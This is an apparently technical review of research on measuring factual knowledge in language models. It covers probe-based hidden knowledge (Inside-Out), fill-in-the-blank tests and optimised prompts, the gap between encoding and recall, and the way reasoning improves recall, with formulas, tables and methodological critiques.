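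## Knowledge measured relative to a scoring method

Different tests can give conflicting results about whether the same weights contain a fact. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben-David and colleagues therefore define how well a model knows a fact relative to a scoring method, which is any function that uses the model to rate how likely a candidate answer is to be correct. The score might be the probability that the model writes the answer, or the output of a probe on the model's activations. The degree of knowledge is calculated the same way from either score, so the researchers could check whether a model knows more according to its activations than according to its outputs.

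### Counting pairs of answers

Take the question of what the capital of France is. The correct answers, the set *A*, include "Paris" and "the city of Paris". The plausible wrong answers, the set *B*, are names of other cities, such as "London" and "NYC". The definition pairs every correct answer with every wrong one and counts the pairs in which the scoring method *S* gives the correct answer the higher score:

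$$K_q(S) = \frac{1}{|A|\,|B|}\sum_{a \in A}\,\sum_{b \in B} \mathbb{1}\big[S(q,a) > S(q,b)\big]$$

The term in the sum is 1 if the inequality holds and 0 otherwise, so $K_q$ is the share of pairs in the right order. Random scores would give a $K_q$ of about 0.5. The degree of knowledge, *K*, is the average of $K_q$ over all the ways of wording the question. A stricter version, *K\**, is 1 if *K* is 1 and 0 otherwise, so one misordered pair under any wording rules out full knowledge.

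*K* depends only on the order of the scores, so doubling every score or moving the threshold for calling an answer correct leaves it unchanged. *K* also compares answers only within a question, so a scoring method can't raise it by detecting which questions are easy for the model. Many tests of truthfulness probes lack this safeguard because they pool true and false statements about many subjects.

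Gekhman and colleagues call a scoring method external if it uses only the probabilities that the model gives to output tokens, and internal if it can also use intermediate activations. A model has hidden knowledge of *n* facts if some internal method *T* finds more knowledge on average than every method in the set *E* of external ones:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} K_i(T) \;>\; \max_{S \in E}\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} K_i(S) + \Delta$$

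The margin Δ excludes differences that could easily be due to chance.

### Who makes the Volvo B58?

The researchers illustrate the definition with a question they gave Google's Gemma 2 9B: "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The Volvo B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses. But BMW makes an engine also called the B58, so the name can lead a model trained on text about both to a wrong answer. Two of the six candidate answers are correct and four are wrong, which makes eight pairs of one correct and one wrong answer.

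| Candidate | Correct? | Answer probability | Length-normalised probability | True-or-false judgement | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | ≈ 0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | ≈ 0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | No | ≈ 0 | 0.041 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |
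| **Pairs in the right order** | | **3 of 8** | **2 of 8** | **5 of 8** | **8 of 8** |

By answer probability, "Volvo" beats every wrong answer except "BMW", which gives three correct pairs, and "Volvo Buses" beats none.

This score puts long answers at a disadvantage because it multiplies the probabilities of all their tokens. The length-normalised score corrects for this by taking the *n*th root of the probability of an answer with *n* tokens. In this case, the correction lifts "BMW Group" just above "Volvo", so the score orders one fewer pair correctly.

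For the true-or-false judgement, usually written P(True), the researchers show the model the question with a proposed answer, ask whether the answer is correct, and use the probability of the "correct" option as the score. "Volvo Buses" now scores higher than three wrong answers and ties with "BMW Group", which counts as a failure because the formula requires a strictly higher score. "Volvo" scores higher than two wrong answers, bringing the total to five successful pairs.

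The probe gets all eight pairs right, so by this method the model knows the fact fully, at least for this wording. But some of the differences are small. For example, "Volvo" scores 0.080 and "BMW Group" scores 0.065. If the probe were used as an ordinary classifier with a threshold of 0.5, it would reject all six candidates, including the two correct ones. Full knowledge in this sense means only that the probe ranks the correct answers above the wrong ones.

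The result also depends on the list of candidate answers. If the only candidates had been "Volvo" and "BMW engines", all four methods would have scored 1 out of 1. Gekhman and colleagues therefore take most of their candidates from the model's own answers, which tend to include the mistakes it is prone to make.

### Three models and four relations

The full study tested the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B on about 1,700 questions each. The questions were about a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, a musician's record label or a book's author. The researchers chose these relations because the answers are hard to guess and fairly unambiguous, whereas a question about where something is could be answered with a city, a state or a country.

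For each question, the researchers generated one answer by choosing the most likely token at each step (greedy decoding) and sampled 1,000 more. The reference answer was missing from these for 64% of the questions, so they added it. Another language model, Qwen2.5 14B, judged which answers matched the reference, because requiring the exact wording would have missed most of the correct ones. For the question about manufacturers, about 9% of the answers it accepted were wrong. A single wrong judgment can change *K\** from 1 to 0 or from 0 to 1, so the researchers rely mainly on *K*.

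Their internal method was a linear probe whose input was the model's hidden state after the model had processed a question and a candidate answer. They trained the probe on 2,000 other questions, each with one correct and one wrong answer, and picked the layer that worked best on a small separate set.

The probe found more knowledge than any of the three external methods for every model and every relation, and all twelve differences were statistically significant. On average, *K* was 40% higher in relative terms with the probe than with the best external method, so if the external method had scored 0.50, the probe would have scored 0.70. The average gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama.

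P(True) was the best external method in every case. Llama's gap is small because P(True) far outperformed the other two external methods on that model. Comparing the probe only with the probabilities of generating the answers would have made Llama's gap much larger. Models can therefore be better at judging an answer than at producing it, and some knowledge that looks hidden under one external score shows up under another.

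*K* is defined as an average over all wordings of a question, but the researchers used a single wording to save computation. Their figures for full knowledge therefore don't show that the knowledge would hold up if the questions were reworded, and other experiments suggest that rewording can be a serious obstacle.

### Correct answers the models never gave

For 56% of the questions, all the model's answers were wrong. To test whether the model could still recognise a correct answer, the researchers added the reference answer to the list of answers. For 9% of all questions, the probe ranked that answer above every wrong one, although the model had never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

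They also give a figure of 7.2% under a stricter criterion, which requires that no correct answer appeared in any form, that the reference answer had a probability below 1%, and that the probe ordered every pair correctly. The probability limit adds little, since an answer that fails to appear in 1,000 samples very likely has a probability below about 0.3%. The difference between the two figures may come from questions like the one about the bus, for which Gemma sometimes wrote "Volvo" but never "Volvo Buses".

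These cases make up only about one in eight of the questions that the models never answered correctly. For the rest, the probe also failed to rank the right answer first. Still, it is surprising that the probe ranks an answer the model practically never gives above every answer it does give for so many questions.

A probe that can recognise good answers should also help to choose among them. The researchers tested this by picking the answer the probe scored highest among the 1,000 samples. The table shows the percentage of questions each method got right.

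| How the answer was chosen | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 9B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 22.1 | 18.8 | 22.7 | 21.2 |
| Most frequent sample | 23.7 | 19.7 | 22.6 | 22.0 |
| Sample with the highest probability | 23.6 | 20.0 | 23.2 | 22.3 |
| Sample with the highest probe score | 25.4 | 22.0 | 23.7 | 23.7 |
| Highest probe score, with the reference answer added | 34.5 | 33.9 | 27.6 | 32.0 |
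| Perfect choice among the samples | 44.2 | 38.9 | 49.8 | 44.3 |

Using the probe to choose among sampled answers improved on greedy decoding by 2.5 percentage points, a relative gain of 12%. Choosing the most probable sample achieved nearly half of that gain. The comparison left out P(True), the strongest external method, so it doesn't show how much of the remaining gain required access to activations.

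With the reference answer added, the improvement over greedy decoding rises to about 52%. Nobody could get this gain in practice, because it requires already knowing the answer, but it shows how much the models lose by never proposing the right candidate. The last row shows that the models also often produced a correct answer somewhere in 1,000 attempts, but the probe failed to pick it. *Inside-Out* suggests that some of those answers were lucky guesses.

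Gemma had the largest gap in *K* but gained only one percentage point from the probe. This can happen because a probe that ranks one correct answer above 90 of 100 wrong ones scores 0.9 on *K* but still chooses a wrong answer. A large amount of hidden knowledge, by this definition, may therefore be of little use for answering questions.

### Whether the comparison is fair

One good internal method is enough to show hidden knowledge, but it has to beat every possible external method. No study can try them all, and Gekhman and colleagues report results for three. They also tried asking the models to state their confidence as a number, but this worked poorly in early experiments. The 40% gap is therefore best read as the lead of one probe over three particular external scores. A better external method could narrow or close that gap, and a better probe could only widen it.

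By definition, the best possible internal method also can't be worse than the best external one, because internal methods can use everything inside the model, including the states from which it computes its output probabilities. But a linear probe on a single layer was enough to outperform the external methods, and by a large margin in Gemma, which is the more interesting result.

The probe learned from labelled examples, while the external scores used none. This matters less for any single score, because fitting a threshold or rescaling the values wouldn't change the order of the answers. A trained combination of several scores could change it. A fairer comparison would be between the probe and a classifier trained on the same 2,000 questions, with inputs such as P(True), the answer's probability, its length, and the probability of the same words without the question.

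To keep the probe from learning the facts itself, the researchers removed test questions from its training data. For marriages, they also made sure nobody appeared as the subject in one set and as the answer in the other. A probe trained on other couples can't have learned who someone in the test set married, so any information about that must come from the model.

The probe might also recognise something easier than correctness. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) points out that an influential earlier probe was tested on trivially false statements, such as one about zebras flying, which a probe can reject because they are improbable text. Gekhman and colleagues instead used wrong answers sampled from the model itself with extra randomness. They also trained mostly on questions that the model could answer. If they had mixed in many that it couldn't, the correct answers would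 have come mostly from the first kind of question and the wrong answers mostly from the second, so the probe might have learned only to tell the two kinds of question apart.

The probe could still have learned to prefer probable answers, because in training the correct answer was always the model's first choice and the wrong one came from a more random sample. That preference can't explain the most striking cases, because it would lead the probe to rank an answer that the model never gives near the bottom. The wrong answers may also have been worse in form, for example less like the standard name of a person or company, and the probe might then favor an added reference answer because it comes from a database. One could test this by adding a wrong name from the same database and checking how often the probe ranks it first.

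Finally, a model may be able to detect an error without knowing the answer. For example, it may be able to tell that BMW doesn't make a certain bus without knowing who does. *Inside-Out* raises this objection against earlier studies, which classified statements one at a time, and argues that ranking all the candidates for one question is much better evidence of knowing the fact. Ranking is better evidence, but a probe could also put the right answer first by elimination. If the model associates a novel with nineteenth-century Russia and every wrong candidate is a modern American, the probe can rank the right author first even if the model stores no link between the author and the book. This becomes less likely as more candidates fit everything else the model knows.

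### Studies with other models and baselines

Other studies have found similar gaps with different measures. In *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025), one probe predicted the correct option and another predicted the option the model would choose. From the middle layers on, the first probe was right more often than the model. The second often predicted the model's choice with over 90% accuracy, so the activations contained both the right answer and the different answer the model was about to give. *Revealing economic facts* (2025) reports that a linear model trained on hidden states and a few dozen examples often estimated economic statistics better than the language model's written answers did, in models of up to 70 billion parameters. These results extend the finding to other tasks and, in the second study, to larger models. But both studies compare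 a trained probe with the model's answers, which are easier to beat than the best external score.

Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, compared activations with an external score, length-normalised probability. They averaged the difference between the hidden states for correct and wrong answers to fifty questions, and used the resulting direction to score new answers. On school science questions, the direction beat length-normalised probability by 9.7 to 32.0 percentage points in five models. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, a direction calculated from fifty of the set's own questions beat it by 38.1 to 51.8 points. Length-normalised probability is not the hardest score to beat, though, since P(True) outperformed it for every model and every relation in *Inside-Out*.

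Armstrong and colleagues also had a model generate five answers to general-knowledge questions and used the direction to choose one. Accuracy was 35.3%, compared with 36.0% for greedy decoding. They attribute this to the change in format, since the direction came from short answers and the model wrote longer ones. The gains in *Inside-Out* from choosing answers with a probe may likewise depend on the close match between its training and test answers.

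Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) found in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* that most of the hidden information was already in the output. They asked Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half of them did, but the model answered "yes" every time. A probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with a score of 0.964, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The difference between the model's output scores for "yes" and "no" also separated them, with a score of 0.887. The model always answered "yes" because that difference was always positive. Moving only the threshold for "yes" raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. In an eight-billion-parameter model, the probe's lead over the output scores was only 0.008.

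Villuri and colleagues conclude that most of what researchers call hidden knowledge is already in the output scores. However, a misplaced threshold can't explain the results of Gekhman and colleagues, because their measure, *K*, doesn't depend on a threshold. Their P(True) method also ranks answers by the difference between two output scores, and their probe outperformed it. The task matters too, because the prompt contains everything needed to check a logical conclusion, while a model has to recall the maker of a bus from its weights.

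A second result from the same study casts more doubt on probes. When models wrote their own conclusions, a classifier using only ten features of the text, such as its length and completeness, predicted correctness at least as well as probes on the activations. Names of spouses and companies offer fewer clues of this kind than whole sentences, but it would be easy to run the same check on them.

Several other studies give the output side a trained classifier or remove what it already explains, and the probe's advantage shrinks:

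- *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) added hidden states to a baseline that combined several kinds of output information. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, this raised the score by between 0.002 and 0.060 across two models and two tasks.
- Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, found that controlling for the model's confidence in its output removed 60.3% of the probe's signal on average in 14 models. Methods that read only the output could not recover the rest.
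- In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), hidden states improved predictions of correctness by about three percentage points at most over features of the prompt, which was within the noise.

These three studies mostly predict which questions or responses a model will get wrong. A method can do that by recognising difficult questions, which doesn't help rank the answers to a single question. The studies therefore don't refute the pairwise result, but they make it doubtful that a lead over three untrained scores would be as large against a well-trained external score.

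A different control is to read another model's activations. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) trained probes to predict from the question alone whether a model would answer correctly. Probes on a different model's activations usually did about as well as probes on the model's own. On about 80% of the factual questions, the models were either both right or both wrong, so one model's activations were a good guide to the other's success. On the remaining questions, where only one model was right, a model's own activations had a small but consistent advantage, closing about 5% of the gap to perfect prediction. Some of the signal therefore seems to depend on what a particular model has learned. Questions that required mathematical reasoning showed no such advantage.

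Experiments without a probe also support the idea of unspoken knowledge. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) gave 16 open models the first token of the correct answer and let them continue. For answers of at least two tokens, this corrected 40% to 50% of the errors in all but the three weakest models. The first token also narrows the possible answers, so some of the corrections may be guesses. To check this, the researchers compared correct beginnings with wrong ones that suggested the same type of answer and had been equally probable. The models continued the correct beginnings more confidently, although they had rarely produced them on their own.

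*Knowing Without Naming* (Xia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did something similar with vocabulary, asking six models to name words from their definitions. After a model had failed 21 times, giving it the correct first letter raised its success rate in English by 50 percentage points compared with another attempt without the letter. The models could also pick most of the words they had failed to name from four options. But when the researchers replaced the correct word with a wrong one that fit the definition, the models chose the wrong word in 28% to 41% of cases. Recognition therefore depends partly on inference from the definition, and the same may be true when a probe ranks a name that the model never produced.

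### Where the hidden knowledge is

A fact that appears neither in the prompt nor in the probe's training data must come from the model's weights. If the probe ranks the answers correctly because the model has the fact, the result shows that the weights contain it, but not which weights do.

Gekhman and colleagues probed the layer where a linear classifier best distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. As with any probe, this doesn't show which of the layers up to that point supplied the link between the bus and its maker, or whether later layers use it.

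The probe reads the model's state after the model has processed both the question and the candidate answer, "Volvo Buses". The model may therefore link the two through something it learned about the company rather than about the B58. A model that can complete a fact in one direction often fails in the other, so the weights that help confirm an answer may differ from those needed to produce it.

Researchers could calculate *K* for the probe at every layer and map the results, as they do with causal tracing. *K* would probably rise in the middle of the network. Ashuach and colleagues found that a model's own activations begin to have an advantage at around layer 10 to 15, and Armstrong and colleagues got their best results between 56% and 70% of the way up. Such a rise can mark the point where the model has worked out whether an answer fits, so it wouldn't establish that the model stores its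 facts there. The probe that Villuri and colleagues trained on logical conclusions followed a similar pattern. It found little in the first few layers, improved through the middle of the network and levelled off by layer 16, even though the premises were all in the prompt and the model had no stored fact to retrieve.

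## How prompts, context and reasoning change what a model can recall

Rewording a question, adding text around it or letting the model reason first can lead the model to state facts that it failed to state before. Some of these changes can also lead it to correct answers that it never learned.

### Fill-in-the-blank tests

*Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019) introduced LAMA, a test that turns triples into sentences with a gap, such as "Dante was born in ___". Under the paper's definition, a model knows a fact if it fills the gap correctly. The largest part of the test has 34,039 facts from Wikidata covering 41 relations, with one handwritten sentence template for each relation. Every answer is a single token, and all models choose from the same list of about 21,000 tokens.

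The larger of two BERT models ranked the right answer first for 32.3% of these facts. Always giving the most common answer for each relation would have scored 22.0%. BERT did much better on one-to-one relations such as capitals (74.5%) than on many-to-many relations such as shared borders (24.3%). The right answer was among its top ten about 60% of the time. For the birthplace of Francesco Bartolomeo Conti, for example, it gave Rome a slightly higher probability than Florence, the correct answer, so its answer was counted as wrong.

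Petroni and colleagues regarded such scores as a lower bound on what a model knows, because a different sentence might have worked better. They compared this to a database that stores a relation as "works-for" and returns nothing when a user searches for "is-working-for".

Other researchers then looked for better prompts. In *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?* (2019), Jiang and colleagues collected alternative wordings from existing text and by paraphrasing, then combined the answers from several prompts. This raised accuracy from 31.1% to 39.6%. *AutoPrompt* (2020) automatically searched for tokens that made the right answers likely on up to 1,000 other facts about the same relation. The resulting prompts were often gibberish. The one for a person's citizenship included "badminton pieces internationally representing".

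Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, dropped the requirement that a prompt consist of words at all. Their method, OptiPrompt, puts a few trainable vectors $v_1$ to $v_m$ around the subject and the gap. It leaves the model's weights alone and adjusts only the vectors, to make the right answers to *N* training facts about a relation as likely as possible. The quantity it minimises is

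$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P(o_i \mid s_i, v_1,\dots,v_m)$$

where $s_i$ and $o_i$ are the subject and object of the *i*th fact. With the smaller BERT model, the handwritten sentences scored 31.1%, AutoPrompt 42.2% and OptiPrompt 48.6%.

### Correct answers from random weights

Zhong and colleagues found that the facts in such collections follow patterns, which can help a model guess test answers even though none of the training facts appear in the test. Antarctica is the right answer to 72% of the test's questions about continents, and French to 60% of those about native languages. A simple classifier that only linked words in the subject's name to answers got 24.6% of the whole test right. It learned, for example, that anything with "football" in its name probably belongs to FIFA.

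To find out whether optimised prompts exploit these patterns, the researchers replaced all of BERT's weights with random numbers and trained new prompts for the resulting network. On a slightly smaller version of the test, OptiPrompt scored 50.8% with the trained model and 19.9% with the random one. A network with random weights contains no facts, so its correct answers must have come from the prompts. Nearly all of these answers were the most common one for the relation, which the trained prompt vectors could make the network give for every subject.

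AutoPrompt scored 0% with random weights, but this doesn't rule out the same problem. Its prompts for six relations made the trained BERT give the most common answer more than 95% of the time. One of them made BERT answer "bishop" for every person whose position the test asked about. Even a natural change of wording can have a similar effect. With "has the position of", BERT answered "bishop" 9.5% of the time. Adding "a" at the end raised this to 50.9%, although "bishop" is right in only 27.3% of cases.

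Zhong and colleagues separated the facts that were easy to guess from the others. They counted a fact as easy if the simple classifier predicted it correctly, or if a BERT model with random weights or random token vectors did so after training on the same facts. Subtracting 19.9% from 50.8% would not give a correct measure of BERT's knowledge, because BERT may also store some of the easy facts.

| Prompt | Accuracy on hard facts | Accuracy on easy facts |
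|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.3% | 41.5% |
| Mined and paraphrased | 25.6% | 47.0% |
| AutoPrompt | 26.7% | 68.2% |
| OptiPrompt | 33.0% | 75.6% |

AutoPrompt's advantage over the handwritten sentences almost disappears on the hard facts. OptiPrompt still gains 8.7 percentage points there, so it probably brings out some facts that BERT learned in its original training. The researchers caution that a prompt might also predict some of the hard facts from subtler patterns.

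Prompts of this kind could also make a causal trace misleading. If a prompt makes BERT answer "bishop" for everyone, restoring certain states might well recover that answer, but those states need not contain any information about the person in the question.

The survey *Give Me the Facts!* (2023) suggests that optimised prompts may score higher because they fit the distribution of the answers or because they resemble the model's original training text. If resemblance helps, researchers could test for a fact by recreating the context in which it probably appeared during training.

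### Five profiles of a fact

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) built a test on this idea. It has ten tasks for each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, and they ran it on 13 models. One fact is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of another band, Friends Again.

Two of the ten tasks test whether a model has encoded the fact. In one, the model gets the Wikipedia text up to the point where Paterson's name should appear and has to continue it. In the other, it gets the same text followed by a question asking for the bassist's name. The researchers added the second task because chat models often continue a text plausibly without stating the fact.

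Four tasks test whether the model can recall the fact without the passage. Two direct questions ask for the bassist, one in wording close to Wikipedia's and one in everyday language. Two reversed questions ask for the band that Paterson formed with the others. The last four tasks are multiple-choice versions of these questions.

Each model answered every question eight times, and another language model graded the answers. A question's grade, *g*, is the number of correct answers divided by the number of correct and incorrect ones, leaving out answers that were too vague to judge. If $E_f$ contains the two encoding tasks for a fact *f* and $Q_f$ the four open questions, the definitions are

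$$\text{encoded:}\ \exists\, q \in E_f,\; g(q) > 0.5 \qquad\qquad \text{known:}\ \forall\, q \in Q_f,\; g(q) > 0.5$$

A model therefore has to pass only one of the two encoding tasks, but all four of the open questions. It never reasons before the encoding tasks, since it might then work out the answer from other facts. It attempts the open questions both with and without reasoning, which the researchers call thinking. Every fact then gets one of five profiles:

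- **Encoding failure:** The model neither encodes nor knows the fact.
- **Recall failure:** It encodes the fact but doesn't know it, even with thinking.
- **Direct recall:** It encodes the fact and knows it without thinking.
- **Recall with thinking:** It encodes the fact but knows it only with thinking.
- **Inference without encoding:** It doesn't encode the fact but knows it with thinking, perhaps by deduction or an educated guess.

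The table shows the percentage of facts with each profile for five of the models.

| Model | Encoding failure | Recall failure | Direct recall | Recall with thinking | Inference without encoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.6 | 10.9 | 72.2 | 14.9 | 0.3 |
| GPT-5 | 4.0 | 12.2 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 0.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.1 | 19.6 | 65.7 | 10.3 | 0.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.1 | 31.6 | 36.2 | 8.6 | 0.5 |
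| Gemma 3 1B | 85.2 | 13.0 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models, among the strongest available at the time of testing, encoded 95% to 98% of the facts. Without thinking, they failed to recall about a quarter to a third of all the facts. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle for such models is now recalling facts rather than storing them.

The passages can't usually reveal much about the answers, because the researchers selected facts that the preceding text doesn't make easy to guess, and the smallest Gemma model passed an encoding task for only 14% of them. A stronger model might still infer more from the same clues. Researchers could check this by giving the strong models similar passages about events that happened after their training data ends.

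The researchers' figures for the Gemma models suggest that a larger size helps a model both store and recall facts, although they conclude that it doesn't necessarily help with recall. Among encoded facts, direct recall rose from about 6% in the smallest model to 47% in the largest. Recall failures also rose, from 13.0% of all facts to 31.6%, but the largest model had encoded far more facts that it could then fail to recall.

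### Rare facts and reversed questions

To see which encoded facts are hard to recall, Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the most visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages with facts from the least visited fifth. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of the popular facts and 94.5% of the rare ones. It directly recalled 84.6% of the encoded popular facts but only 63.3% of the encoded rare ones. In the strongest models, many rare facts seem to be present but harder to recall, although researchers have often attributed errors on such facts to a failure to store them.

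Reversed questions were harder than direct ones for every model except Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-5 passed both direct questions for 82.9% of the facts it had encoded, and both reversed questions for 74%. When the models could choose from four options, nine of the 13 did better on the reversed questions, and the other four did about equally well on both kinds.

This difficulty is usually called the reversal curse. Calderon and colleagues argue that a model that recognises the right answer to a reversed question must have stored the association in both directions, and that its problem is therefore recall.

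The multiple-choice results don't establish this, because once "Love and Money" is listed as an option, the model can start from the band and check whether Paterson belonged to it, which is the direction it learned. A model that had stored the fact in only one direction could therefore pass the test. The results do show that the weights contain a link between the band and the bassist that the model didn't retrieve when asked the open question.

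Facts that a model knows in only one direction also account for many of the recall failures. The larger models failed only the reversed questions for 40% to 50% of the facts they didn't know, and failed the questions in both directions for another 15% to 30%. A researcher who tested only whether GPT-5 could name the band's bassist would count many of these facts as known.

Rewording the questions without changing their direction made no significant difference to the models' overall success in any of 104 statistical tests. This seems to conflict with earlier studies in which wording mattered a great deal. But the formal and everyday questions were both clear and carefully checked, and overall scores can be similar even if models recall some facts only with formal wording and others only with everyday wording.

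### How much comes from the definitions

The gap between encoded and known facts depends partly on the rules for counting them. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a model has a 90% chance of passing any task about any fact, and that its results on different tasks are independent. Requiring one success in two encoding tasks and four successes in four open questions would give

$$1 - 0.1^2 = 0.99 \qquad\qquad 0.9^4 \approx 0.66$$

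The model would encode 99% of the facts but know only 66%, even though the passage had made no task easier. These figures are close to the real ones for the strongest models. Assuming independence exaggerates the effect, because a model that passes one question about a fact is more likely to pass another. Still, some of the reported gap must come from comparing an easy standard with a strict one.

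The same rules could also produce the pattern for rare facts. If the chance of passing each task were 95% for popular facts and 80% for rare ones, the model would encode nearly 100% of the popular facts and 96% of the rare ones, but know 81% and 41%. The gap would be much larger for recall than for encoding only because the encoding standard is so easy to meet. So the measured figures don't show whether rarity affects recall more than it affects storage.

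Other findings don't depend on this difference in standards. Direct and reversed questions both require two successes out of two, so the calculation can't explain why reversed questions were harder or why the gap disappeared with multiple choice. It also can't explain why thinking helps, since the model must pass the same four questions with and without it.

In the models trained to reason, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that the model had encoded but couldn't recall directly, compared with 5% to 20% of those it had not encoded. If every fact had the same chance of passing, these two rates would be the same. But they could differ simply because some facts are easier than others, since easier facts would tend to pass the encoding tasks and also benefit more from thinking.

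Calderon and colleagues repeated the analysis with other grade thresholds, up to 0.99, and their main conclusions held. That doesn't answer the objection, because they still required one success for encoding and four for knowledge. It would be fairer to compare single tasks, such as the same question with and without the preceding passage, or to require success on both encoding tasks and both direct questions.

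### Why reasoning helps with simple facts

Other studies have also found that reasoning helps models recall facts, even when the question takes no deduction, such as naming a bassist. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, on trivia questions. It got 45.2% right without reasoning and 60.1% with it. Telling it to think step by step raised this to 61.2% but slightly lowered its accuracy in mathematics. Ma and Hewitt suggest that models have had much more training in reasoning about mathematics than in using reasoning to remember.

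They then used reinforcement learning to reward the model for correct answers to trivia questions, which raised its accuracy to 70.0%. On a different set of questions, taken from Google searches, accuracy rose from 30.7% to 34.9%. The reasoning became only slightly longer and didn't look better to a human reader. In many cases where the trained model did better than the original, it just stated the right answer sooner.

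In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) looked for the causes. They used models whose reasoning can be switched on or off, so the weights were the same in both cases. They drew up to 100 answers per question and counted how often at least one was correct. Reasoning raised this figure for all three models on both sets of questions, and nearly doubled it in one case. Reasoning didn't help more on questions labelled as needing several steps than on simple ones, so breaking a question into parts can't be the main explanation. They found evidence for two other explanations, mostly in experiments with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

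One explanation for why reasoning improves recall is that the extra text gives the model more computation. To test this, researchers replaced the model's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think." repeated until it was as long as the original. This text contains no information about the question, but accuracy rose from 0.206 without reasoning to 0.262 on one set of questions, and from 0.457 to 0.554 on the other.

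To check whether the model just works better in reasoning mode, perhaps because it had more training in that mode, the researchers also tried using the sentence just once, with reasoning still switched on. The long version did consistently better, so length itself matters. But on the first set of questions, performance improved only up to about 2,000 tokens of dummy text and then declined.

Each extra token adds a column to the grid of hidden states, where the model can do more computation on the question before it answers. But information in the grid moves only to later tokens and higher layers, so a result from the top layer can't return to the bottom one. When a model writes out its reasoning, it can put such a result into words, which enter the bottom layer as new input. Dummy text doesn't allow this, which may be one reason it never helped as much as real reasoning over many attempts.

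The second explanation is that recalling related facts makes the right one easier to recall. For example, when asked for the tenth king of Nepal without reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Flash named the wrong man. With reasoning, it listed the kings in order and arrived at Birendra. The researchers extracted the facts from the reasoning, removed any statement that gave the answer, and gave the model the rest with reasoning switched off. It then answered correctly. When given dummy text of the same length, it named the seventh king.

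Across all the questions, such lists recovered most of the benefit of reasoning and worked considerably better than dummy text of similar length. On one set of questions, a list worked just as well as the full reasoning. A list can also help by elimination, since a model that has just read the names of nine kings is unlikely to offer one of them as the tenth. The filter removed only statements that linked the answer to the question, so the answer could still appear elsewhere in the list. But the model wrote the facts itself without searching the web, so any help they gave came from its own weights.

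Related facts may work much like the Wikipedia passages in Calderon and colleagues' encoding tasks. Those passages put the model in a context like the one in which it learned the fact, and a reasoning model can write part of such a context for itself. This complicates the search for a fact's location, because the states an answer depends on may change with reasoning even though the weights don't. A causal trace for the tenth king could only find effective states within the question if reasoning were switched off, but with it on, the answer might depend on states at the names of the earlier kings, which the question doesn't mention.

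### When the intermediate facts are wrong

A model can also recall false facts while reasoning towards an answer. Gekhman and colleagues used a language model with web search to check each fact in the reasoning. On one set of questions, the final answer was right 41.4% of the time when all the facts were correct, and 26.4% of the time when at least one was false. On the other set, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

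Hard questions probably lead to both more false facts and more wrong answers, which would produce such a gap even if the false facts did no harm. The researchers therefore compared different attempts at the same question, and the gap was smaller but still there. This makes it more likely that false facts mislead the model, although an attempt that goes wrong early for some other reason could produce both kinds of error.

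Choosing only attempts whose facts had passed the check raised average accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3% on one set of questions and from 56.9% to 59.8% on the other. The researchers present this as a sign of what better training might achieve. It would be an unfair test of what the model knows, because the check uses information from the web.

### Asking for everything at once

Every test so far depends on somebody choosing the questions. Giordano and Razniewski (2026), in *Beyond Questions*, instead ask a model to list everything it knows about an entity. Their benchmark, BeQu, covers 10,000 entities taken at random from Wikipedia. The standard prompt asks for facts as triples, suggesting 50 to 100 or more for very popular subjects and as few as 5 or 10 for obscure ones.

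For each entity, the researchers collected the Wikipedia article and up to 20 other web documents. A language model extracted reference triples from these, about 110 per entity on average. Another model then judged the answers on precision and coverage. Precision is the share of the answers' statements that the documents support. Coverage is the share of reference triples that follow from the answers' statements. It is usually called recall, but that word has another meaning in this report.

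In September and October 2026, the researchers tested 20 models on a sample of 500 entities. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest coverage, at 34.9%, with 64.0% precision. GPT-5 Nano had much higher precision, at 92.8%, but only 8.9% coverage.

They also varied how much three of the models reasoned. The table gives precision first and coverage second.

| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
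|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.3% / 17.2% | 79.7% / 24.7% | 76.9% / 30.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.5% / 24.4% | 84.2% / 26.5% | 85.1% / 26.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.2% / 23.5% | 87.9% / 26.2% | 88.6% / 24.5% |

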